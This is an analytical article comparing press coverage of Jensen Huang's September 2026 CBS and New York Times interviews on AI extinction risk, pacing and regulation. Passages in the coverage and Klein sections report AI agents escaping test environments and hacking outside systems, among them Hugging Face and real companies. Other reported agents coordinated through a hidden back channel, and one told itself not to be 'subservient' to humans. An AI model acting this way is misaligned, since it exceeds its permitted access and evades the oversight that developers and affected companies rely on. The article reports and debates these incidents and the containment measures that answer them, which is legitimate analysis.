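# Press reaction to Jensen Huang's September 2026 interviews on AI risk

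## What did Huang tell CBS, and what was he responding to?

Jensen Huang is the co-founder and chief executive of Nvidia, the American company whose chips much of the AI industry runs on. In September 2026 he gave two interviews about the dangers of AI, especially existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. Jo Ling Kent, the senior business and technology correspondent of CBS News, conducted the first. CBS released an excerpt on 18 September and broadcast the interview on *CBS Sunday Morning* on 20 September. The New York Times published the second, a longer conversation with Ezra Klein, on 23 September. Huang told Kent that there was a "0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He called the warnings of catastrophe irresponsible and suspected hidden motives behind them, and he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could without releasing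 unsafe products.

Demand for AI has made Nvidia the most valuable company in the world, as Hong (2026) noted in *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, the Fortune article that contains most of Huang's answers to CBS. Its customers include Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable AI models). Axios, which interviewed Huang in July, described Nvidia as a major partner and supplier to both, so Huang was contradicting his own customers when he rejected the labs' warnings. Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned on 23 November, when Nvidia announced that its board had reinstated him.

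### The dispute over pacing

Huang joined a dispute about pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of stronger AI models so that safety work can keep up. In July, employees of AI companies published an open letter asking the US government to help make pacing possible. The dispute intensified sharply in September. Early that month, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that some researchers who develop advanced AI believe it could threaten human life, Kumar reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects AI Doomsday Fears* for India's Free Press Journal. Coxon also thought Anthropic was moving too quickly. By the middle of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was telling the whole industry to slow down.

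Amodei argued that the companies need more time to put safety precautions in place. According to Hong, who draws on a Reuters report, Amodei proposed international cooperation and independent evaluators who would check the labs against common safety standards. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had earlier argued that regulation would hinder AI companies, but in September he took much the same position as Amodei. Two of the people asking for a slower pace were therefore running companies that would have to slow down. Huang told Kent he found this baffling, and his suspicion about motives starts from it.

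President Donald Trump rejected the calls for more regulation, arguing that existing criminal and civil law can handle whatever problems AI causes. On 19 September, the day between CBS's excerpt and its broadcast, he announced an "AI Force" modelled on the US Space Force and promised to appoint an AI "czar", though Hong points out that he named nobody for the job and set no timetable for either. Trump gave competition as his reason, writing on Truth Social that the United States was ahead of China and that he would not stifle the growth of something bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

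Huang had criticised alarmist talk about AI months before the September interviews. In March, during a panel at Nvidia's technology conference, he was asked how Anthropic could have better handled its messy contract negotiations with the Pentagon. He answered with advice for technology leaders in general: "Warning is good, scaring is less good" (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia’s Huang Urges Tech Leaders to Avoid AI Fearmongering*, 2026). In July he was blunter, telling Axios that the idea of AI ending humanity was "complete nonsense", and he used the same words about the forecast that AI would destroy half of American jobs. He thought the greater danger was that such talk would scare workers and companies away from using AI. He urged policymakers to consult more than "one or two" chief executives. Without naming any company, he also suggested that some companies raise safety concerns in the hope of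 regulations that favour them.

On 10 September he extended this suspicion to computer security. He told a Goldman Sachs conference that there was so much conversation about cybersecurity because the industry was "getting ready to launch some products". Axios' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) took this as a dismissal of recent AI fears in general. So the charge of ulterior motives was at least two months old when he repeated it to Kent and it made headlines.

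### The call at the All-In Summit

On 14 September, four days after the Goldman Sachs conference, Huang took a call from Trump during an on-stage interview for the All-In Podcast at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles. He put the president on speaker for the audience. Scribner (2026) reported the exchange for Axios in *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* ("doomer" is a dismissive word for someone who warns that AI may cause a catastrophe). Trump told Huang that the robots would not take over and that AI would not take over the world. "The whole thing is a hoax," he said, meaning the recent wave of warnings. In the reply that Scribner quotes, Huang changed the subject and promised that every industry, company and state would win in "the AI race of America".

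Reporters disagreed about whether Huang accepted the word "hoax". Jacob Fox thought he did. The headline of his PC Gamer article, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump he agrees*, goes on to say that the two men agreed "the AI doomsayers are perpetrating a hoax". The article's evidence is another remark Huang made to Trump, "you saw through all of that". Dina (2026) wrote in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*, an article for The Next Web, that Huang "did not adopt the word" and instead called apocalyptic predictions "not grounded in science".

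Both readings have some support. If "all of that" refers to the warnings, then Huang was telling Trump that there was something to see through, which is close to calling them a hoax. But "hoax" was Trump's word, and it does not appear in any of the replies that Fox's headline or Scribner quotes. It does appear in the title of the YouTube video of the session, which begins "Jensen Huang: The Doomer Hoax", and this probably added to the confusion. Huang's remarks outside the call are also hard to square with a belief that the warnings are fraudulent. He said that people should take whistleblowers seriously, and he praised Coxon for having "great courage", which would be odd if he thought Coxon was spreading a hoax. Most likely, Huang went along with the president during the call and was more careful when he spoke for himself. Scribner also noticed the difference and called Huang's tone the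 more nuanced of the two.

Huang's remarks on pacing at the summit seem to conflict. He said AI companies should pause or pace their work "if they feel that ...", but Fox's article also quotes him as saying of a slowdown that Nvidia is "not going to let that happen". Both could hold if a single company stops because it has lost control while the rest of the industry carries on. However, that would leave pacing to each company's own judgement, and Amodei was asking for common standards and outside evaluators precisely because he did not want that.

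Dina highlights Huang's remark about pausing and contrasts it with the CBS interview as evidence that his position had hardened. The headline dates the remark to August and the text puts it "weeks earlier", but the text also ties it to the All-In Summit, which Scribner reported on the day, 14 September. CBS's excerpt came only four days after the summit. Huang may have changed his mind in that time, but it is at least as likely that he held both views at once and stressed whichever suited the question.

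In the same week, Huang spoke at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. He opposed new laws specific to AI and argued that safety is an engineering responsibility for each company, according to the news agency IANS's *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026). He later repeated both points to Kent.

### Huang's answers to Kent

CBS presented the interview as a reply to the labs. Its report on the excerpt, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed*, contrasted Huang's view with that of the industry leaders who had recently warned that companies might have to slow down. Hong and Kumar, whose articles are the source of the quotes below, print his answers without Kent's questions. The reader has to guess most of the questions, and in two places the guess matters.

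The first remark gave the interview its headlines. In Kumar's fuller version, Huang began with "However it’s characterised", then denied that the world would end in 2030 and put the chance at 0%. The opening words suggest that Kent had just described somebody's forecast to him, but whose forecast cannot be established. Hong, Kumar and IANS don't name the forecaster, and the summary of CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* mentions only "predictions that AI could destroy humanity in a few years". Coxon is an obvious candidate, because Kumar presents Huang's remarks as following from Coxon's resignation, but the warning Kumar describes doesn't include a date.

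Huang probably meant more than his answer to CBS literally said, which was that the world would not end in one particular year, or at most by that year. In July he had called the end of humanity "complete nonsense" without naming a year, so the year in his answer most likely came from the question. He supported his answer by saying that the dire warnings are not grounded in "science", the same phrase he had used at the All-In Summit. Dina observes that this is a claim about evidence, not probability. A forecast can lack good evidence and still have some chance of coming true. To rule the catastrophe out, Huang would need some positive reason to think it cannot happen, and the reports of the interview quote none.

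Huang also spoke about the warnings' effect on the public. "Scaring people is unnecessary," he said, and he argued that AI companies should put their engineering resources into safety and into verifying that their systems behave as they should. He gave similar advice in March, but then he also welcomed warnings, which he did not do this time.

Huang then questioned the motives of people who warn about the end of the world. He said their claims were "stirring fear across America" and that it made no sense to him that these particular people were making them, "so they must be doing it for ulterior reasons". He added, "It is irresponsible, and I don’t know what their motives are." IANS reports that he wondered whether political, commercial or attention-seeking considerations lay behind some of the warnings. The argument is weak. Huang cannot see why people who build AI would call it dangerous,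 so he infers that they must be hiding something. In the quoted passage, he does not consider the simpler explanation that they believe what they say. He also does not say whom he means. Hong takes him to mean the industry's leaders, which fits with his praise for Coxon, who had left a job in the industry to give the warning. If Hong is right, Huang credits an employee with courage but suspects executives of ulterior motives for saying broadly similar things.

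Two reports quote Huang on speed in ways that leave rather different impressions. Kumar, writing on 19 September from the excerpt, quotes him as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else." The next sentence adds that the industry should "never ever" ship products before they are ready or deliver products that are unsafe. Hong, writing the day after the broadcast, quotes him as saying, "We should go as fast as we can, but not faster than we should." Just before that, Huang said that compromising safety "can't happen". The quotes appear to be from two passages of one interview, and both passages pair speed with a condition.

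The missing question matters here too, because "anyone else" could mean China, rival companies, or the executives who were asking for a slower pace. If Huang meant China, he was declining to treat AI as a race, but if he meant the executives, he was telling the industry to ignore Amodei. The two articles don't make clear whom he meant.

The conditions differ too. A promise not to ship an unsafe product limits what a company releases but not what it trains, and training is what the advocates of pacing want to slow down. A lab could follow Huang's rule while building ever stronger models without releasing them. The version in Hong's article goes further, because "not faster than we should" implies that development can be too fast, but it leaves open who decides when that point has come. Judging from his remarks at Dreamforce, Huang would leave the decision with each company's engineers.

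Hong reports that Huang sees safety as primarily an engineering issue and thinks lawmakers should hold companies accountable under existing laws before rushing into new ones for AI. Trump had taken the same position days earlier. Huang also told Kent to "read between the lines" of what the labs were requesting. "They’re actually not asking for more laws," he said. He argued that the labs wanted relief from existing laws, and warned against letting them use a "doomsday narrative" to get it.

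Hong quotes no example of a law the labs want to escape, and the proposals Hong attributes to Amodei would add checks on the labs without obviously removing any. Perhaps Huang meant that a special statute for AI might replace ordinary liability, making a lab that had passed its inspections harder to sue. That would fit his complaint in July about companies seeking regulations "to their advantage". The worry is reasonable for any industry that helps write its own rules, but supporting it would require evidence from the text of a proposal, and in the passages Hong quotes, Huang leaves his listeners to infer it.

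Huang also conceded that concerns about AI safety are legitimate. Hong only briefly paraphrases this, in a sentence that also repeats the charge that the public warnings lack a scientific basis, so it is hard to tell how much Huang was conceding. He may have meant only that AI products, like cars or aircraft, can be badly made and need testing. Or he may have meant something closer to his remark at the All-In Summit that an AI company might feel it was out of control and should then stop.

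## How did Tom's Hardware and other news outlets report the CBS interview?

The earliest reports drew on a short excerpt that CBS released on Friday 18 September. Journalists at other outlets had little more to quote until Sunday, when CBS broadcast the interview and a 46-minute version went online. Some of Huang's caveats appear only in articles published after the broadcast.

A much more detailed account of the long version appeared in Chinese on the business site Huxiu. *黄仁勋专访火力全开* (roughly, "Jensen Huang's interview, all guns blazing"; 小金牙, 2026) quotes Huang at length and often includes Kent's questions. Because the answers are translated, the article is better evidence of what Huang was replying to than of his exact words. Huxiu's summary on the page wrongly dates the interview to 2024 and attributes it to *60 Minutes*, but the article closely matches the English quotes in Fortune and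 elsewhere and clarifies some points that those reports leave open.

### The excerpt: CBS, Bloomberg and IANS

CBS was the first to shorten Huang's remark about speed. On Friday evening, CBS News quoted only the words "as fast as we can" in its headline, and a *CBS Evening News* clip used the same words in its title. By Sunday, the emphasis had moved to Huang's rejection of "doomsday narratives", the subject of the headline on the article that Kent and two colleagues wrote to accompany the broadcast. Neither that headline nor the summary line mentioned speed. Other newsrooms therefore had two stories to choose from, and most chose the one about whether AI would end the world over the one about how fast it should develop.

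Bloomberg reported the interview on the first day. Dina credits the report to Ian King, and the report's web address gives Huang's estimate as a 0% chance that the world will end "in 2030". Nearly everyone after King wrote "by 2030", which is further from Huang's words but closer to what he evidently meant, since the worry was not limited to that one year.

On 19 September the Indian agency IANS led with Huang's "zero" risk remark. Its short report was fairly complete for one based on an excerpt. It included Huang's condition that firms should not release systems that are unready or unsafe, and contrasted his view with those of Amodei and Altman. It also cited Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, who had said that week that frontier AI must help humanity and remain under human control.

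IANS paraphrased Huang inaccurately when it reported that he told CBS a catastrophe triggered by AI was "senseless". In the wording that Hong quotes, Huang said it made no sense to him that these particular people were spreading claims about the end of the world. He also rejected the catastrophe itself, so the paraphrase doesn't reverse his position, but it turns a remark about the speakers' motives into one about how likely a catastrophe is.

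### Tom's Hardware

Tom's Hardware, a website about computer components, published the news article *Jensen Huang says there is '0% chance' AI destroys the world* (Shilov, 2026) at 10:55 UTC on Sunday 20 September. That was 6:55 a.m. in New York, about two hours before *CBS Sunday Morning* normally starts.

The full headline makes four claims: that Huang sees no chance of AI destroying the world by 2030, that he wants to go as fast as possible, "irrespective of anyone else", that he "dismisses Anthropic doom warnings", and that he "rejects new regulations". The site puts quotation marks around the figure in the first claim and the whole of the second. The other two are its own summary of his position and need checking.

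Kent brought up Anthropic. According to 小金牙, she opened with two groups of people: the heads of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, who wanted to control the pace of frontier AI, and whistleblowers who warned that humanity could die out within ten years. In the quoted answers, Huang refers to "they" and "these companies". Neither 小金牙 nor Hong quotes him naming Anthropic, and neither does Kumar, who reported the excerpt a day before Shilov.

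He came close to it once, when Kent asked about regulation and he mentioned one laboratory with four cybersecurity incidents and another with several. Anthropic had disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into outside systems, the last of them on 9 September, so anyone following the news could tell that the first laboratory was probably Anthropic. But he was hardly dismissing a warning, since he was arguing that existing law already covers such incidents and went on to describe what the engineers should learn from them: safer test environments, closer monitoring, and disclosure so the rest of the industry can learn too.

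The phrase "Anthropic doom warnings" also merges Kent's two groups. Anthropic's chief executive had asked for a slower pace. Kent attributed the forecast of extinction within ten years to whistleblowers, the best known of whom, Coxon, had left Anthropic. The distinction mattered to Huang's answer because he called the ten-year forecast completely wrong but said that the underlying concern about safety was not wrong. He also thought it very reasonable for the labs to move more researchers and computing power into safety work. A reader of the headline would probably conclude that he had dismissed the safety concern and the labs' response to it too.

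A day after Tom's Hardware added the name, Fox Business did the same, giving its own report a page title about "AI extinction warnings from OpenAI, Anthropic". The name is a reasonable guess about whom Huang had in mind, because he did suspect the motives of people in the industry and Anthropic's chief executive was the most prominent of those calling for a slowdown. But in a headline that also contains two real quotes, the guess looks like something Huang said.

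The claim about regulation is better supported. Kent asked why AI should not have a regulator like those for food and aviation. Huang replied that governments should enforce existing laws before writing new ones, and he challenged Kent to name what was missing. He then listed several laws that already apply, including those on unauthorised access, damages and product liability. "Rejects new regulations" slightly overstates his position, because his challenge implied that a gap in existing law could justify a new one. It is still a fair summary, especially as he had opposed new AI-specific laws at Dreamforce a few days earlier.

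The subheading of Shilov's article is a question, "What about by 2031?" It is a joke about Huang putting a date on his certainty, but there is a serious point behind it, since a 0% chance by 2030 is compatible with almost any chance afterwards.

Huang's other remarks answer the standfirst's question, though. His "complete nonsense" remark in July mentioned no date, and in the long version of the CBS interview he rejected extinction within ten years, or by 2036. 小金牙 put this answer in the Chinese headline, in which Huang calls the claim that AI will wipe out humanity "within ten years" completely wrong. Shilov's article was published too early to draw on the broadcast, so the standfirst is a fair response to the excerpt, but it misleads readers who take it as a gap in Huang's whole position.

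小金牙 also explains the odd opening of Huang's 2030 remark, "However it's characterised". Kent had brought up Trump's description of the warnings as a "hoax" and asked several times whether Huang agreed. Huang did not use the word. He questioned the motives of the people spreading the fear, then said that 2030 would not be the end of the world. He was most likely referring to Trump's label and avoiding a question about the president, rather than correcting a forecast that Kent had just read out. The choice of year therefore looks less deliberate than the headlines suggest, although it remains unclear where 2030 came from.

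Huxiu also reported Huang's answer inconsistently. In the key points above the article, Huang puts the probability of extinction within ten years at zero. In the quotes below, he gives zero as the probability for 2030 and calls the ten-year claim completely wrong. Both versions reject the ten-year claim, but only the key points give a probability for it.

### The New York Post, TMZ, Fox Business and Fortune

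The New York Post and TMZ, a celebrity news site, also published on 20 September, and both led with the same figure. The full headline of the Post's *There's a '0% chance' AI will end the world by 2030* (Hussein, 2026) ends with "Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang assures", whereas TMZ used the verb "claims" in *Nvidia CEO Claims There's A '0% Chance'* (2026).

Those two verbs show more of an attitude than anything else in the headlines. Assuring people of something implies some standing to know it, so the Post's version lends Huang authority. "Claims" distances the headline from his statement. Tom's Hardware and Bloomberg used "says", which does neither. Hussein's first sentence also favors Huang, reporting that he called the predictions overblown "doomsday narratives". Only the last two words are in quotation marks, and "overblown" understates his position, since he had just put the chance at zero.

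TMZ made much the same joke as Tom's Hardware. Its opening sentence says Huang sees absolutely no chance of an AI apocalypse, then adds "well, at least not in the next 4 years". On Free Republic, an American conservative forum where a user reposted the start of Hussein's article, the keywords included "3moreyears". Three sets of people seem to have thought of this joke within a day, which suggests that Huang's phrasing prompted it.

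Despite the joke, TMZ gave its readers plenty of material against Huang. It followed his remarks with OpenAI's disclosure of six incidents. In some of them, agents had communicated through a back channel, and one agent had told itself not to be "subservient" to humans. TMZ also cited a report that an AI-generated intelligence assessment had nearly led the American military into a war with China, and it ended with Coxon, who had appeared on its own programme. It left readers to draw the connection and did not itself argue that these episodes showed Huang was wrong. Some are also weaker evidence than others. The faulty intelligence assessment shows that people can trust AI too much, which is a different danger from a system escaping human control.

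Fox Business followed on Monday morning, 21 September, with *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears* (Revell, 2026). The headline used Huang's full sentence about 2030 but left out the percentage. Without it, "2030 is not going to be the end of the world" sounds a little more like ordinary reassurance and less like a calculation. The summary lines kept the percentage, along with Huang's charge of irresponsibility and his preference for existing laws. Fox Business classified the piece as news, not opinion.

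Fortune published Hong's article that afternoon and focused on motives. The headline begins with "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons" and then says that Huang calls "AI leaders" irresponsible. Huang's own phrase was "the people who are doing it". As with Anthropic in the Tom's Hardware headline, an editor or reporter replaced a pronoun with a likely candidate. Fortune's summary line attributes the 0% figure to Huang but then adds that "the AI pioneers may have their own motives for pushing AI slowdown", so it is hard to tell whether the suspicion is Huang's or Fortune's.

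### Two remarks about speed

Tom's Hardware's headline describes the industry as going "as fast as we can, irrespective of anyone else". In Fortune, Hong quotes Huang as saying "as fast as we can, but not faster than we should". These look like two versions of one sentence. If they were, one outlet would have misquoted him, because either Tom's Hardware left out "but not faster than we should" or Fortune left out "irrespective of anyone else".

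They almost certainly come from two answers. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*, a second article from the Indian newspaper that published Kumar's, reports that the first remark answered a question about whether AI progress should slow down and whether a slowdown would affect America's position against China. In that article, Huang's reply ends with "irrespective of anybody else". Kumar and Shilov have "anyone", a sign that reporters were transcribing by ear. In Kumar's version, Huang then promised never to ship products that are unready or unsafe.

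The second remark about speed is part of a different point. Hong puts it directly after a sentence about compromising safety. 小金牙 prints the two speed remarks as separate quotes and returns to the second while discussing whether people should trust Nvidia. In that quote, Huang goes on to discuss the laws that apply to a company whose unsafe products hurt people. 小金牙 groups the quotes by topic and puts the sentence about compromising safety after the speed remark rather than before it, so readers can't reconstruct the order of the conversation from this article. But the two quotes continue differently, which is hard to explain if Huang made the remark only once.

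Neither outlet misquoted him. Tom's Hardware printed a complete sentence but left out the next one, which IANS and Kumar had both reported the day before. The omission matters because that sentence contained the only limit on speed Huang is known to have given in the excerpt. The promise about unsafe products was available to Shilov, but the headline could not have used "not faster than we should" unless CBS had released that answer early, and no report from before the broadcast quotes it.

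The cut also changes who "anyone else" refers to. In the headline, the phrase is followed directly by "dismisses Anthropic doom warnings", so readers will naturally take it to mean Anthropic and the other advocates of pacing. As an answer to a question about China, the same words can mean that America should set its own pace whatever China does. In a similar spirit, Huang told Kent elsewhere in the interview that a Chinese cure for cancer or new source of clean energy would be good for Americans too. Someone who thinks this has less reason to use competition with China to justify speed.

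This reading is more likely, but it isn't certain. The question had two parts, and 小金牙 takes the reply as a direct answer to Silicon Valley's calls for a slowdown. Huang may have meant both. Readers who see the question can recognize the ambiguity, which the headline removes.

Hong's selection made Huang sound more moderate in Fortune than he did in the excerpt, by about as much as Tom's Hardware made him sound more reckless. A reader who sees only "not faster than we should" would get the impression that Huang differs from Amodei mainly about where the limit lies. That reader would not learn that Huang called for maximum speed when Kent asked him directly about slowing down.

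News outlets disagreed about whom Huang meant by "we." CBS took it to mean technology companies. The Free Press Journal took it to mean the United States in its headline and Nvidia in the body, where Huang promises that Nvidia would never deliver anything unsafe. If he was speaking only for Nvidia, the promise matters much less in this dispute, because Nvidia makes the chips and the frontier labs train the models that people are worried about. IANS took it to mean firms in general, which fits the rest of the interview better, since Huang talked mostly about what the labs should do.

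### What the articles gave readers to judge by

Apart from their choice of quotes, the reports differ in the context they supply. The table compares five of them.

| Report | Words quoted in the headline | States Nvidia's financial interest | Gives the other side | Reports that Huang called safety concerns legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IANS, 19 September | "zero" | No | Yes: Amodei, Altman and Nadella | No |
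| TMZ, 20 September | "0% Chance" | No | Yes: Coxon and recent incidents | No |
| Free Press Journal, 21 September | "As Fast As We Can" | No | Yes: Amodei, Altman, Musk and recent incidents | No |
| Hong (Fortune), 21 September | "They must be doing it for ulterior reasons", "irresponsible", "doomsday narratives" | Yes | Yes: Amodei and Altman | Yes, in a brief paraphrase |
| 小金牙 (Huxiu), 21 September | The rejected claim that AI will wipe out humanity "within ten years" | Yes, with Huang's reply | Yes: Amodei, Altman and the whistleblowers | Yes, at length |

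All five articles included opposing views in some form, but most came from before the interview, including the quotes from Amodei, Altman, Nadella and Coxon, which are about AI in general. No one in the articles responds to Huang's figure or to his charge about motives. Hong asked Nvidia for comment but got no immediate answer.

The Free Press Journal came closest to replying directly to the call to go as fast as possible. It reported that OpenAI had introduced a formal framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. OpenAI had acknowledged at the same time that the industry had not solved monitoring and alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers intend, by acceptable means) well enough to keep scaling at full speed indefinitely. The article also described how Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. It included Google's defence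 that the model stopped each time it recognised that the systems were real, and that the company did not regard this as misalignment.

Nvidia's financial interest is the more striking omission. IANS, TMZ and the Free Press Journal identify Huang only as the head of Nvidia. Many readers know that Nvidia sells the chips, but perhaps fewer will consider that slower development of AI models could mean fewer orders. Hong mentions twice that Nvidia's chips power the industry and adds that its market value has risen with demand for AI.

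小金牙 reports that Huang was asked in the interview why the public should trust his judgement on safety when his company and his own fortune depend on AI. He replied that safe AI is in Nvidia's own interest because its success depends on customers being able to deploy its products safely, and he called his attitude "responsible optimism". Hong gave the facts behind this objection, the most obvious one to Huang's views, but left out his reply. Three of the five reports included neither the facts nor the reply.

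The last column of the table matters most for portraying Huang fairly. Hong's paraphrase is so brief that a reader could mistake it for a courtesy. In 小金牙's account, Huang says the forecast is wrong because it has no scientific basis, but he stresses, and repeats, that the worry behind it is "not wrong". He compares AI to air travel, where he says more people work on safety than on developing new aircraft. He thinks the labs spent their first ten or fifteen years getting the technology to work and are now becoming product companies, which have to put far more effort into testing.

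In comparing AI to aircraft, Huang accepted that AI products can fail and hurt people, and that the labs should spend more on preventing this. He did not concede that a system might become impossible to control, which is the part of the warnings that has no close counterpart in aviation. Leaving the remark out hides his agreement with the labs that they need to do more safety work, so the disagreement looks wider than it was, but it does not hide any sympathy for the extinction forecasts.

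### Reporting and comment

These articles contain very little criticism of Huang. IANS and the Free Press Journal only report what he said and give the context of the dispute. Hong's Fortune article does not dispute any of his arguments either. It is slanted in places, as when it opens with the "chaos of AI doomerism" around Altman and Amodei, but that phrase is unkind to the people Huang was criticising and does not challenge him.

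小金牙 writes more colourfully and says Huang seemed to detest the ten-year forecast. 小金牙 also devotes a section to whether Nvidia is untrustworthy by nature, but fills it with Huang's replies and does not judge them.

TMZ put its joke at the end of its opening sentence, where nobody could mistake it for Huang's view. Shilov's joke is the entire standfirst, directly under a long news headline, where even people who read no further will see it. It is the clearest comment in the coverage from 18 to 21 September that outlets presented as news, but it casts doubt only on the date. Dina had already questioned the figure itself on 19 September, in an analysis for The Next Web.

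## What did Huang tell Ezra Klein, and how was it reported?

On 23 September, three days after the CBS broadcast, The New York Times published a longer interview in which Ezra Klein pressed Huang on many of the same questions. Klein, a journalist who co-founded the news site Vox, hosts a podcast for the newspaper's opinion section. He recorded the episode at Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, and they also discussed jobs, energy and Chinese models. Much of the later comment on Huang responds to this interview rather than the one with Kent. TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview* attacks the Klein interview, while the software engineer Bryan Cantrill (2026), in *Fool's Expertise*, defends most of what Huang said.

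### From containment to closing the labs

Klein kept returning to an incident at OpenAI. Agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and now belongs to Nvidia. Many people took this as a sign that AI was slipping out of control. Dina (2026) reports in *'Don't ship the product'* that Huang saw two engineering problems. The first was containment, meaning that testers must isolate an agent properly. The second was alignment, which he described as telling the software which ways of reaching its objective are off limits.

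The fullest account of the exchange is *黄仁勋最新访谈* ("Huang's latest interview"), a Chinese-language article by 冷眸 (2026) for Huxiu. In it, Huang describes an agent as software that makes plans to reach a goal. He reasons that if developers define the goal incompletely, the agent will naturally look for the most direct route. He finds nothing mysterious in several agents working together either, since programs have long run side by side across computer networks.

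This is a reasonable description of how such an incident happens, but it makes alignment sound easier than it is. Developers would have to foresee every route they want to forbid, and the system would have to comply. Klein asked what should happen if the labs don't know how to do that. Huang replied, "If your product is not ready to ship, don't ship the product."

Klein then pointed out that OpenAI had not released the system that escaped. Huang's promise to Kent had also left out unreleased systems, and his reply to Klein partly addressed them. He said that a lab that knows what went wrong should find the root cause and improve its process. If a lab says that it cannot contain its experiments at all, he said, "the answer is that we have to shut the labs down". TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says AI labs that can't control their systems should shut down* (2026) quotes his reason: "Because the cost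 to humanity, the damage is too great." Huang also mentioned civil and possibly criminal liability.

None of the CBS quotes goes this far, but the condition is very strict. By Huang's definition, a lab has an engineering problem and can carry on if its containment usually works, or if it has explained its last escape but can't rule out another. Cantrill calls the OpenAI escape "a pedestrian failure of containment", which supports Huang's view that nothing uncanny happened. But people keep making ordinary mistakes, so a safeguard that depends on nobody making them will sometimes fail.

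Klein also asked about a company that loses control of the technology it is developing, rather than a single product. Huang promised to close Nvidia if this happened there.

### Klein's objections

For his main objection, Klein cited the employees' open letter on pacing, which more than 1,300 people had signed by then, and its claim that competitive pressure keeps any one company from slowing down on its own. Huang rejected this. "These are companies with agency," he said, comparing them to a carmaker that knows its new car is unsafe and can decide not to sell it. He could not believe that "all of Americans, around 400 million of us" were pushing the labs to launch untested products. That reply does not address the letter's claim, which blames competition, not the public.

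The letter's argument also holds even if companies can stop. A lab that stops alone may lose its customers, and if a rival builds much the same system a little later, nobody is safer. Carmakers face less of this problem because safety rules bind them all. Huang's best answer is liability. If every lab must pay for the harm it causes, the reckless ones also have a reason to slow down, even without an agreement. This works when victims can sue afterwards and the company can pay, but it works badly in the case Huang raised, where the harm to humanity is too great for any company to cover.

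冷眸 reports that Huang wants the United States and China to cooperate on AI safety, because unsafe AI in either country can hurt everyone. That is a sensible reply to the fear of losing a race, but it further complicates his position, since he had just said the companies do not need outside coordination to slow down.

Huang was baffled by the legal relief he believed the labs wanted. He told Klein it was the first time he had known a chief executive to say that pacing required exemptions from antitrust and product liability rules. This may be what he had in mind when he told Kent that the labs were "not asking for more laws". The antitrust request is fairly easy to understand, since competitors who agree to slow down together can look like a cartel. TechSpot reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI already face a lawsuit over such an agreement, and that the plaintiffs call the plan self-serving.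 Relief from product liability would be much harder to justify, since a company does not need it to slow down, but Huang did not name a lab in that remark that has asked for it.

Klein also doubted that the public could trust the labs to police themselves. Huang agreed with part of the open letter and supported independent safety auditors. He had already proposed third-party evaluation, modelled on financial audits, at the All-In Summit nine days earlier, according to Huxiu's *黄仁勋最新Allin现场对话录* (2026), so he was not conceding the point to Klein. Listed companies cannot skip a financial audit because the law requires one. Huang prefers existing laws to new ones, so it is unclear who would make a reluctant lab submit to a safety audit, or what an auditor could do after finding a serious fault.

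Huang said that Nvidia puts about 80% of its work into verifying that a design does what it should, and 20% into the design itself. He estimated that most labs put 80% into capability. He expects that balance to flip, and thinks the computing power used for evaluation could grow tenfold.

These are round numbers from a conversation. Taken literally, they mean that a lab moving capability work from 80% to 20% of its budget would cut that work by three quarters unless the budget grew. Keeping the work at its present level would take four times the budget. So Huang rejects calls for a slowdown while recommending a shift that could cause one. Nvidia has less to lose from this shift than from a pause, because labs also need chips to run evaluations. The comparison with chips also has a weakness, because engineers can check a chip against a detailed specification, and nobody has written a complete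 one for how a general-purpose AI model should behave.

Klein also asked whether recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, takes the technology beyond what ordinary software engineering can handle. Huang replied that computing has always worked this way, since software helps to design the computers that run the next generation of software. Agents now review their own work, save the methods that succeed and produce material for training later models. He accepted that this loop is getting faster, but said that this doesn't excuse releasing untested products and that companies need a controlled release process. His concession matters more than he allowed, because a faster loop gives people less time to check each step inside the lab, and a release process only controls what leaves it.

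Huang also objected to words that make agents sound alive. When Klein described systems that work relentlessly towards a reward, Huang answered that they have no willpower, only electrical power. He noted that programmers were already using words such as "spawn" and "kill" for ordinary computer processes decades ago. He is right that such words don't prove a system has a will, but Klein's worry doesn't depend on its having one. In Huang's own explanation of the OpenAI incident, software takes the most direct route to a badly defined goal, and it can cause harm that way without wanting anything.

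### Hinton's estimate and the radiologists

Klein also asked Huang about Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped pioneer the methods behind modern AI and has put the chance that AI destroys society at about 10%. "I would tell Geoff that it's irresponsible to say all that," Huang replied. He said the figure was not grounded in science or research. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026), an Axios article, gives Hinton's estimate as 10% to 20% and quotes Huang as adding, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific."

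Hinton would partly agree. Scribner points out that in August he told CNN that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there is too little evidence to calculate a probability. The two men therefore disagree less about how reliable the number is than about whether a respected scientist should give it to the public. Huang's objection also applies to the figure of 0% for 2030 that he had given CBS, which nobody has calculated either. In the same interview in which he said "Enough predictions", he predicted that AI would create more jobs than it destroys and, according to 董's article for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火，安全问题可以靠工程解决*, that the supply of computing power would not overtake demand in the next two or three years.

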